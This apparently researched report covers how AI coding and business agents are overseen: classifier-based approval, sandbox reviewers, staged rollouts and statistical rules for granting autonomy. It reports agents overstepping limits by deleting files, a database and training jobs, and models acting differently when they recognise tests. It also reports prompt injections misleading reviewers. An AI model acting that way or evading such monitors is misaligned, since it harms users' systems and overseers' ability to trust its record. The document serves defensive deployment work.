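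The classifier in this test ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. They still show that better evidence can matter more than a stricter check. In a related test, an approver that read the whole conversation but didn't see the effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Caper could have helped the developer whose agent deleted 48,218 files by following pointers out of a test area. The mistake wouldn't be visible in a command to clean up a test folder, but it would show up in a list of deleted files, provided the snapshot covered the originals. Running a command in a sandbox first doesn't help with actions that can't be carried out there, such as sending an email. An attacker could also write code that does no harm while it is being observed.

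### Auto-review in Codex

Some developers would rather limit what an agent can reach than have another model judge its actions. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) doubts AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model may judge the same case differently each time. He wants coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, with strict limits on file access and network connections.

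OpenAI's Codex comes closer to this. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that need to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have prompted the user for approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

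| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the AI check | Most reading, edits inside the project, anything a fixed rule allows | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| Hidden reasoning | Not shown | Not shown |
| Repeated refusals | Returns to prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
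| Reported misses on overreaching actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates in the last row aren't comparable, because OpenAI wrote test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. The second row shows a real design disagreement. Codex's reviewer can use a tool's output to confirm that a file is temporary, but hostile text in that output can also reach it. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead the reviewer into approving an action.

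Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, an even higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether auto-review works well or badly. It provides no protection inside the sandbox, where the agent can still ruin every file it has permission to change. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or make a harmful request look innocent.

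The one direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Auto-review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Auto mode made less difference, reducing the share from 0.09% to zero for three Claude models, so most of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves.

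Testing one scenario ten times is less informative than testing ten different scenarios, so even after a perfect score on 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed a few percent of the time on new ones. When these results came out, Willison welcomed auto mode as better than constant prompts but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any version could stop an attack hidden in a software package that the agent runs when following the project's own instructions.

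### Can AI reviewers replace people?

AI models also review finished code, and in some projects they are the only reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that received comments but no formal decision. Developers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people.

The researchers conclude that AI tools can't effectively replace human reviewers, and partly blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests they examined, fewer than a third of the comments contained words linked to serious problems. The conclusion may be right, but the merge rates don't establish it. People are more likely to comment on changes they want, so a pull request with only automated comments may have interested nobody. This would fit with the fact that 20% of the pull requests reviewed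 only by AI were still open, twice the share for those that people had reviewed. A low merge rate might also be a good sign if the tools had found real faults.

A better test is whether review makes the final program more correct. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures this when one model reviews another's work, and counts the errors the reviewer fixes separately from those it introduces. The second count matters because AI reviewers sometimes "correct" code that was already right.

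*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers entirely. It acknowledges that a model may approve a change it doesn't understand, where a person would usually express doubt, and may miss the same faults it tends to write. Its main remedy is to use several AI reviewers, possibly based on different models, and accept a change only if they all agree.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 12% get past both.

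Different models seem to share many mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, they would match about 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had more mistakes in common, so this problem may not go away as models improve. But most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the figure for code review could be very different.

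Running the same model twice still helps to some extent. When one model reviewed the same code twice, only 52.2% of its findings appeared in both reviews, so the second review often added something. But this figure doesn't measure the faults that both reviews missed. A company can measure those by testing its AI reviewers on the same planted faults it uses to test people, and recording which ones each reviewer misses. A second reviewer is worth paying for if it catches faults that the first one doesn't, even if its overall score is lower.

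### Agents that leave safety to each other

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to test whether a team of agents, whose members can check each other, is safer than a single agent. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

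No program could meet both the detection target and the cost limit, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single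 agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model. Another Claude model judged the agents' behavior from their transcripts, so its mistakes could affect these figures.

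Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the manager. Telling them to look for safety problems in the whole system made little difference. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but wasn't reliable either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. It brought most teams close to the single agent's results, although Opus 4.6 was still 8 points short on the news task.

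The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A team of agents that accepts more risk to save money has made a different tradeoff, which isn't always a malfunction. But few hospitals would want that tradeoff to depend on how many agents wrote the program.

Letting a safety lead change any file also conflicts with the advice to keep each agent's permissions narrow. A company can largely avoid this by giving the lead full access to a separate copy of the code, where it can test and repair the whole system, and requiring the usual approval before any of its changes go live.

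## Releasing an agent in stages

An agent can pass its tests and satisfy its reviewers and still do damage on the live system, where the data is messier and other programs are running at the same time. Software teams therefore release in stages. They let the agent affect very little at first, watch what happens, and widen its access only if nothing goes wrong.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out such a sequence for Agentic Workflows, a product that GitHub (2026) opened for public testing in June. A developer describes a recurring job in ordinary language, such as sorting new bug reports, and an agent does it whenever a chosen event occurs in the project. The sequence goes from reports to previews, then a shadow run, then direct changes to the live system. Many software teams would add a canary release before that last step.

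| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only: the agent describes what it found | Whether it understands the material | Exactly what it would change | Someone who reads the reports and notes the errors |
| Preview: software displays each proposed change without making it | Whether the agent's decisions are good | Whether the changes would work | A saved copy of each proposal, and of what people did instead |
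| Shadow run: the agent handles real cases but changes only a copy | Whether the changes work, including when runs overlap | How customers and staff react | A tested rollback, an alarm and someone to answer it |
| Canary release: the agent handles a small share of live cases | Real consequences on a small scale | Most rare or slow faults, and those that need high volume | Separate results for the canary group, and a limit that stops the release |
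| General release: the agent handles every case | Faults that appear at full volume | Faults that take months to surface, and attacks nobody has tried yet | No next stage, but the alarm and rollback must stay in place |

### Why a preview is not a shadow run

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to sort its bug reports by labelling them, closing duplicates and opening a task for each new fault. In GitHub's design, the agent can't make these changes itself. It records each proposed change in a file, as the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes, and a separate program checks the proposal's format, limits and authorization before carrying it out. This follows the rule "stage and vet all writes" from GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). It also makes previews easy to produce, because the software only has to skip making the changes.

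The preview shows a developer the full text and labels of a proposed task, or the branch and code diff of a proposed pull request, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*. GitHub recommends running the preview on real events, correcting the agent's instructions, and repeating this until the output looks right. Instructions corrected using the same ten bug reports each time may suit only those ten, so the final check should use new reports.

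A preview can look right even when the changes would go wrong. Suppose two customers report the same crash a second apart. Two runs start, neither finds an existing task for the crash, and each proposes to open one. Each proposal is sensible by itself, but in a shadow run, where both are written to a copy of the project, the developer finds two tasks for the same crash. The copy can also expose a missing permission or a change that fails when it involves another project.

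Previews also break sequences of actions. If the agent proposes closing a report in the morning, the report is still open in the afternoon, so the agent makes every later decision in a situation that wouldn't exist in real use. A shadow run avoids this problem because the copy keeps the agent's earlier changes.

GitHub considers a preview sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision, as with an agent that only adds labels. A shadow run takes more work because the copy has to resemble the live system without being able to affect anyone outside. If the shop copies its customer service system and leaves the email connection on, the trial will send real messages. GitHub also advises keeping the copy small and temporary so nobody starts relying on it as the true record.

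Its advice on record-keeping applies to both stages. The software should save the agent's decisions as they are made, so that nobody has to work them out later from logs. The record should also show whether a person or another program made each later correction. If an old script relabels every report overnight, for example, the changes aren't evidence that the agent's labels were wrong.

Some teams use "shadow" for any trial without real effects, including a preview, so a buyer should ask a vendor which kind of trial it ran. Neither a shadow trial nor a preview shows how people respond. If the agent wrongly closes a customer's report in a copy, the customer doesn't find out and so never complains.

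GitHub's sequence has no separate canary stage, but it has a similar setting that lets a developer preview only one kind of output. The shop could let its agent post real comments while its pull requests stay in preview. This setting limits which actions take effect, while a canary release limits how many cases they affect, and the shop could use both.

GitHub's guidance doesn't include figures on how many faults each stage catches. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on agents that help run networks and computer systems. It reports comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems. It still recommends canary releases and rollback for agents that make changes. For now, the case for these measures rests mostly on arithmetic and long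 practice with ordinary software.

### How a small release limits harm

The number of faulty actions an agent takes before someone stops it is:

faulty actions before detection = actions per hour × share released × fault rate × hours to detect

The number of faulty actions an agent takes before it is stopped is its hourly actions at full release, times the fraction released, times the fault rate, times the hours needed to notice the problem and stop the agent. Suppose a shop's agent would take 10,000 actions an hour at full release, 2% of them faulty, and the shop needs three hours to notice and stop it. At full release, the agent would take 10,000 × 1 × 0.02 × 3 = 600 faulty actions. At a 1% release, it would take 6.

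Because the formula is a product, faster detection limits the damage as effectively as a smaller release. A shop that could stop a full release within two minutes would also have only six or seven faulty actions.

The drawback of a small release is that faults take longer to appear. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and adds a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions.

| Share released | Faulty actions in 3 hours | Average wait for the first common fault | Average wait for the rare fault |
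|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 30 minutes | 42 days |
| 10% | 60 | 3 minutes | 4 days |
| 100% | 600 | 18 seconds | 10 hours |

In a week at 1%, the shop would have only about a 15% chance of seeing the rare fault, which would occur more than twice a day after general release. Widening the release in several steps, say from 1% to 10% to 50%, gives the shop more chances to catch such a fault before every customer is exposed.

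The formula also assumes that detection takes the same time at any share. That is true of a report that someone reads every evening, but not of an alarm that goes off only after several faults. Suppose the alarm sounds at the fifth fault and people then take three hours to stop the agent. A full release causes about 605 faulty actions, and a 1% release causes about 11. The first five happen either way, so the smaller release only reduces the number that follow. If the alarm shut the agent down automatically, both releases would stop at five. The 1% release would then prevent no faulty actions of this kind, and the shop would wait two and a half hours for the alarm instead of 90 seconds. The smaller release would still protect the shop against faults that the alarm doesn't recognise.

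Detection can also fail because the canary is small. Suppose 1% of orders normally lead to a complaint, and the agent raises this to 3% among the 1% of orders it handles. Across the whole shop, the complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.02%, which nobody will notice. The shop has to measure the agent's orders separately and compare them with similar orders handled the old way.

The comparison is fairest if software picks the canary group at random. Many companies use volunteers instead. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe two update channels for its desktop app, one updated about once a day and one with fewer, better-tested versions. People who choose the daily version accept some breakage and may know how to work around it, so a fault they tolerate could still stop an ordinary user. It also helps to assign each customer, rather than each order, to one version, because it is hard to learn anything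 from a customer who gets both in the same week.

### What staging doesn't contain

The formula treats all faulty actions as equally harmful. If one of the six deletes the customer database, as the agent at PocketOS did, avoiding the other 594 does little to help the shop. A small release makes such an action less likely during the trial, but no less harmful if it happens. An agent that handles only 1% of orders may still have access to the data for all of them, so the permission limits have to be in place before the canary starts.

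A short trial does little to limit faults that go unnoticed until after it ends. Suppose the agent's 2% of faulty actions are one-cent overcharges that nobody notices for 60 days. If the agent were released to everyone at once, it would make 288,000 of them in that time. With a one-day canary at 1% before general release, it would make about 283,000, less than 2% fewer. Running the canary for two months would help, but recalculating a sample of orders every night would probably be cheaper and would reveal the fault while the release was still small.

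Other faults appear only when the agent handles a large volume of work. An agent that restarts failed services may work well when it looks after one service in a hundred, then overload a shared database when it restarts all of them after a power cut. It can also overload staff. If the agent refers five doubtful cases a day to them during the canary, it will refer 500 a day at full release, and staff may no longer give the careful answers that made the trial look safe.

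A canary release is also a poor test of how well an agent resists attacks. Attackers gain less from a weakness that affects 1% of cases than from one that affects all of them, so they may wait for the full release. Deployers have to test resistance separately by paying people to attack the agent. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it hired the safety company Apollo Research to do this for two weeks. After Anthropic's fixes, the share of synthetic attacks that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%, on a set that included some attacks Anthropic had never seen.

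### Auto mode: releasing autonomy in stages

Anthropic released auto mode, which lets an agent act without asking a person, in stages. People first had to opt in, and it later became the default.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Status | Safety evidence given for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers due within days | Optional research preview | Anthropic's internal tests |
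| 16 April | Max plan, with one model | Optional | None |
| 18–22 May | Pro plan | Optional | None |
| 1–5 June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Optional | None |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users | Generally available, still optional | None |
| 14 August | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Default for new Claude Code sessions | Experiment with testers, outside attacks, real sessions |
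| After 18 September | Every plan and provider | Default in Claude Code's terminal and VS Code versions | The August results |
| Late October | Pro, Max and Team plans | Default in most other Claude apps | The August results, all from Claude Code |

The March step needed the least evidence. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if a request was ambiguous or the classifier had too little information about the user's systems. Anthropic also recommended using isolated environments. The 17% miss rate in internal tests was acceptable for volunteers who might otherwise have skipped all checks.

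Anthropic's *Changelog* and *What's New* record most of the steps from April to July. They list who could use the feature but give no safety results. They also show that Anthropic added protections. In June, auto mode began blocking commands that discard a developer's local work unless the developer had asked for that. In July, it began asking before forced deletions whose target it couldn't determine. A preview should produce corrections like these, but Anthropic doesn't say whether failures among early users prompted them.

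Making auto mode the default was a bigger step, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about the setting. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August as planned. Anthropic published far more evidence for this step than for any other, including the experiment with paid testers. The company had also made auto mode the default for its own staff. In one internal session, the classifier stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

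Anthropic's comparison of real sessions was hard to interpret because people had chosen their own mode. The release could have produced better evidence if the company had first changed the default for a random tenth of accounts. It could then have compared serious harm in those accounts with serious harm in the rest, regardless of which mode people chose. The August announcement reports no such comparison and doesn't specify what result would have stopped the release.

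The October step has the weakest support relative to its size. Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published data covers only Claude Code. Developers can undo most file edits through version control, but by November some of the other apps could send a person's files to connected services, which is much harder to undo. Results from coding sessions are a poor guide to how often the check would miss that kind of mistake.

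According to Anthropic's documentation, the company can switch auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start with permission prompts. This quickly restores the old level of autonomy, but it doesn't undo anything agents have already done.

Anthropic switched business customers later, mainly to give their administrators time to review the change. In August, it planned to make auto mode their default in Claude Code within about a month. The *Claude Code changelog* dates a version that predates the change to 18 September, so the switch took at least six weeks. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, and administrators could turn it off.

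There are two exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard also start with it, unless the developer chooses otherwise. In that mode, the software refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for the approval in advance.

For the other Claude apps, Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for Enterprise customers. That change doesn't appear in its release notes up to 30 November, but neither does the October change for other customers, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Enterprise change hasn't happened yet.

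## Deciding when to raise or lower the level of autonomy

When an agent gets through every release stage without trouble, its deployer has to decide how much autonomy that record justifies. Suppose people at the online shop have checked 300 of the agent's refunds and found nothing wrong. The agent may be nearly perfect, or it may fail once in 200 cases and have been lucky. A clean record isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but it can rule out high failure rates.

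### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the agent's failure rate. If cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1% after 300 cases without a failure, and below 0.1% after 3,000. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, adds that a reader should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

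A short run of clean approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit, but someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would forecast a one in twelve chance of failure on the eleventh case.

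Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software for controlling agents, would require 29 clean cases in a row to show a failure rate below 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. One rejection resets the count to zero, but a poor agent can keep trying until it gets lucky. By their formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time will reach 29 clean cases in a row after an average of 202 cases, and the scheme will then promote it.

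It is safer to decide in advance how many cases to test and how many failures to accept. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. An agent that fails once in 300 cases therefore has a failure rate below about 1.6%.

All these figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d, failures show up at a rate of d × p, and the bound becomes:

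p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

| Clean cases | Bound if reviewers catch every failure | Bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Vets have the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review vets' methods, which can allow for tests that miss infected animals. Reviewers can also miss faults in an agent's work, and planting faults for them to find measures how many they miss.

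The measured catch rate is also uncertain. The shop's developers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, so their true catch rate could be as low as 39%. In that case, 300 cases in which they found no fault would show only that the agent's failure rate is below 2.6%. Cases that someone approved without reading provide no evidence of the agent's reliability.

### How low the failure rate has to be

The acceptable failure rate falls in proportion to the loss from each failure. Review was worthwhile when p × d × H > c, where H is the loss from an uncorrected error and c is the cost of a review. The deployer can therefore drop review once p is below c / (d × H). Putting that rate into the corrected rule of three gives the number of clean cases needed to show it:

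n ≈ 3 × H / c

The catch rate cancels out because reviewers who miss more failures make the record weaker evidence but also make review less worth keeping. The table assumes that a review costs $30 and catches half of failures.

| Loss per failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15% | 40 | 3 days |
| $4,000 | 1.5% | 400 | 4 weeks |
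| $40,000 | 0.15% | 4,000 | 40 weeks |
| $400,000 | 0.015% | 40,000 | Nearly 8 years |

In every row, the reviews needed to earn the permission cost three times the loss from one failure. These numbers are minimums, because the formula leaves out harm to outsiders and losses that would ruin the company. Failures can also add up even when the rate per action is low. Taneja and Weber point out that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions lead to five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

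Safety tests have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces harmful output either at a given rate or at half that rate, with the two equally likely beforehand. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 test prompts lowers the probability of that rate from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the probability only drops to about 44%.

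Harder tests provide more evidence than longer ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. For failures that are rare and very damaging, however, a deployer is unlikely to gather enough evidence, so it should keep the approval step or find a way to make the failure less damaging. Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 kinds and never lets 13 of them, including deleting a code repository, run unattended, however good the record.

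### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent starts by only observing. Once a person authorizes it, it drafts work in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews all of it. At the next level, it drafts work for real use, but a person approves each draft first. At the top level, it acts alone, and people step in only for exceptions.

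To decide on promotions after the sandbox, software divides the agent's work on a skill into windows of equal size and calculates the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up when:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is also below a fixed limit;
- enough outputs reach a pass mark, if the deployer has a validated way to score them automatically;
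- a person has authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

Lowering an agent's level of autonomy requires no authorization. The software does it when the correction rate gets too high or when the agent's work looks too different from what it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization.

Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible, since a mistaken demotion adds some reviewing time and a mistaken promotion can do much more harm. The requirement for steady improvement is less sensible. Taken literally, it blocks an agent that has never needed corrections, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A deployer could waive this condition for an agent already well under the limit.

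A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend regular checks with planted cases.

Nobody has shown that the promotion rule works in practice. The published trial tested whether the software could detect a drop in quality and recover by changing technique. It did not test whether agents promoted to a higher level of autonomy then performed well enough to justify the promotion. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts, with one AI model writing the answers and another grading them.

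### Soei's evidence for coding agents

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose basing a coding agent's level of autonomy on checked work. They count an agent's claim that it has finished as verified only if an independent check, such as running the changed program, took place after the last edit.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
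| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unverified work |
| L2 | Hand back finished edits without approval of each step | Review only unverified or disputed work | Every claim verified or flagged, and no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | At least 95% of completion claims verified on a set of test tasks |
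| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | Signed records of origin, and independent tests of completed tasks |

An agent would lose a level of autonomy automatically if it got worse on repeated test tasks or in real use, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and Kumar measured how far current work is from these targets, using 45 real sessions from one developer at Intel. They estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, only 42% had been checked, compared with the 95% proposed for L3. The 42% counts tasks even if the check failed, because the prototype records only that a check ran.

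Khan and Kumar took actual measurements, but they only propose the levels and automatic demotion. Their study also shows how much a threshold depends on the measuring method. The first version of their software classed 42.1% of exchanges as unverified. After they extended it to recognise more kinds of informal check, the figure for the same sessions fell to 25.1%. A company that changes its measuring method should recalculate old results with the new method before it promotes or demotes an agent because its score changed.

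### AWS's moving score

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a pattern that customers could build with AWS products. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, with 25% of the weight on accuracy and the rest on safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. The score determines which of four tiers the agent is in, from read-only access to full access with checks afterwards.

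Every agent starts in the lowest tier. To move up, it must score more than five points above the bottom of the new tier throughout the 50-action window. This margin keeps an agent near the boundary from switching repeatedly between tiers. If its safety score falls below a set floor, it moves down at once, whatever its other scores, and the software also restores the last version of the agent that passed its tests. Planted cases in live traffic provide a further check. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70.

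The quick demotion and separate safety floor are good features, but the evidence for promotion is weak. Even 50 actions without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%.

The weighted score can also hide low accuracy. An agent with perfect marks for everything else could enter the top tier with an accuracy of 84% and stay there until its accuracy fell to 64%. The tier then applies to every tool the agent has, although a good record with support tickets is little evidence that it can be trusted to delete accounts. A deployer could keep the 50-action window for demotion but base promotion on a much longer record, judged separately for each kind of action. AWS reports no results from a deployment.

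### When the agent or its work changes

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the agent as it was when the record was made, and to the work it was doing then. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a permission should state after which changes it remains valid. A new model, tool or set of instructions may end it, as may new material in the agent's memory. The permission can also lapse when the agent stays the same but its task changes, for instance from testing code to releasing it.

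Their design combines this with a limit on autonomy that the user agrees to and only the user can raise. Good results may give an agent more autonomy within that limit, but not beyond it. The limit matters because an agent often produces part of the evidence about its own performance, such as the tests it writes and runs.

The usual way to handle updates is to test the agent again after each one. In AWS's pattern, any change to the agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers a new set of tests, including simulated attacks. A single unauthorized tool call during an attack blocks the release. A deployer can also replay saved cases with known answers, which may rebuild much of the agent's track record overnight.

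Some changes happen without anyone noticing, so permissions should also expire. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), expired evidence can't support a promotion to a higher level of autonomy, and evidence from a sandbox counts outside it only if the deployer has defined when it carries over.

A change in the mix of tasks is harder to spot. Suppose 290 of the shop's 300 clean refunds were for damaged goods and ten were for disputed subscriptions. The record shows a failure rate below about 1% for damaged goods, but the rate for subscriptions could still be as high as 26%. If subscriptions grew to half of all refunds, the agent could fail on 13% of them all without contradicting its record.

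Averages can hide such a shift. When Weber and Taneja moved their agent to a new topic, its average quality score was still 0.930 out of 1, but its score for giving clear, realistic next steps was only 0.770. The shop should count each kind of case separately and send unfamiliar kinds to a person.

### Records that flatter the agent

Staff often give a new agent the easy cases and keep the hard ones, so the agent's record is accurate only for easy cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which software releases an agent's answer if it meets a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. The relevant error rate is among the answers the rule would release, so the paper tries different thresholds on randomly assigned pilot cases and has experts grade samples from each.

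Choosing a threshold after seeing the results also makes the agent look better than it is. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold on one group of cases, then measuring performance at that same threshold on another group.

Review can distort the agent's record. If a clerk corrects a refund from $80 to $60 and then approves it, a log that records only the approval will count the refund as the agent's success. More broadly, approved actions show how often the agent fails with a reviewer present. Taneja and Weber point out that the deployer needs to know how often it will fail without one, and they know of no way to work this out from the approval log alone.

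To better estimate how often the agent errs on its own, the shop can grade the agent's original proposals and count every correction as a failure. After raising the agent's autonomy, it can audit a random sample of refunds that nobody reviewed beforehand.

### Copies that fail together

Ten copies of an agent build a track record ten times as fast as one, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, using different models and programming languages. When they ran all the versions on a million inputs, at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated. Variety still helped, as taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

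Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent agents a group is worth. For N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of about 0.7 with one another, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents. The copies were answering questions about common misconceptions, which probably made them more alike than they would be on ordinary work.

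The same arithmetic roughly shows how repetition weakens a track record. Suppose the shop's 300 clean cases were 30 situations, each handled once by ten copies of the agent. With a correlation of 0.7, they would count as about 41 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 7%. The shop should therefore count different situations rather than runs. If one copy shows a serious fault, the shop should demote all of them.

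### Agents that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may then act differently. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it didn't. Test awareness may not have caused this difference, since an obviously dangerous task could lead the model both to mention a test and to act more cautiously. The researchers found no consistent influence of test awareness on outcomes.

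Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which this suspicion had little effect on behavior and another in which it made a model refuse more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue a formal assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

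Until researchers know more, deployers should assume that test results may be too favorable and base decisions to grant more autonomy mainly on the agent's real work. Random audits help, particularly if software picks the cases after the agent has acted, so that the cases contain no sign of the audit. If the agent fails more often in audits than in tests, the deployer should stop relying on the tests.

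### A promotion rule for refunds

Suppose the shop's agent can already issue refunds of up to $20 on its own, while refunds of $20 to $100 need approval. About 30 requests for these larger refunds arrive each day, averaging $60, and each review takes three minutes and costs $3. The shop wants to let the agent pay these refunds without approval when goods arrive damaged or not at all.

The shop could accept a failure rate of about 5% if it considered only cost, but it chooses 2% because some mistakes would leave customers with too little money. Its reviewers have caught 45 of 50 planted faults, so their true catch rate is probably at least 80%, and the shop uses that figure instead of the observed 90%.

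| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Scope | Damaged or missing goods, $20 to $100; the agent may pay or pass the case to a person, but not refuse |
| Evidence | 300 refunds in a row, graded on the agent's original proposal, with at most one failure |
| Waiting time | 30 days after the last of these refunds, so that complaints can come in |
| Authorization | The head of customer service approves the promotion in writing |
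| Fixed limits | $100 per refund and $3,000 a day, whatever the record |
| Audits | Ten paid refunds a day, drawn at random |
| Immediate demotion | Any payment to someone other than the buyer, or any sign that a customer's message has manipulated the agent |
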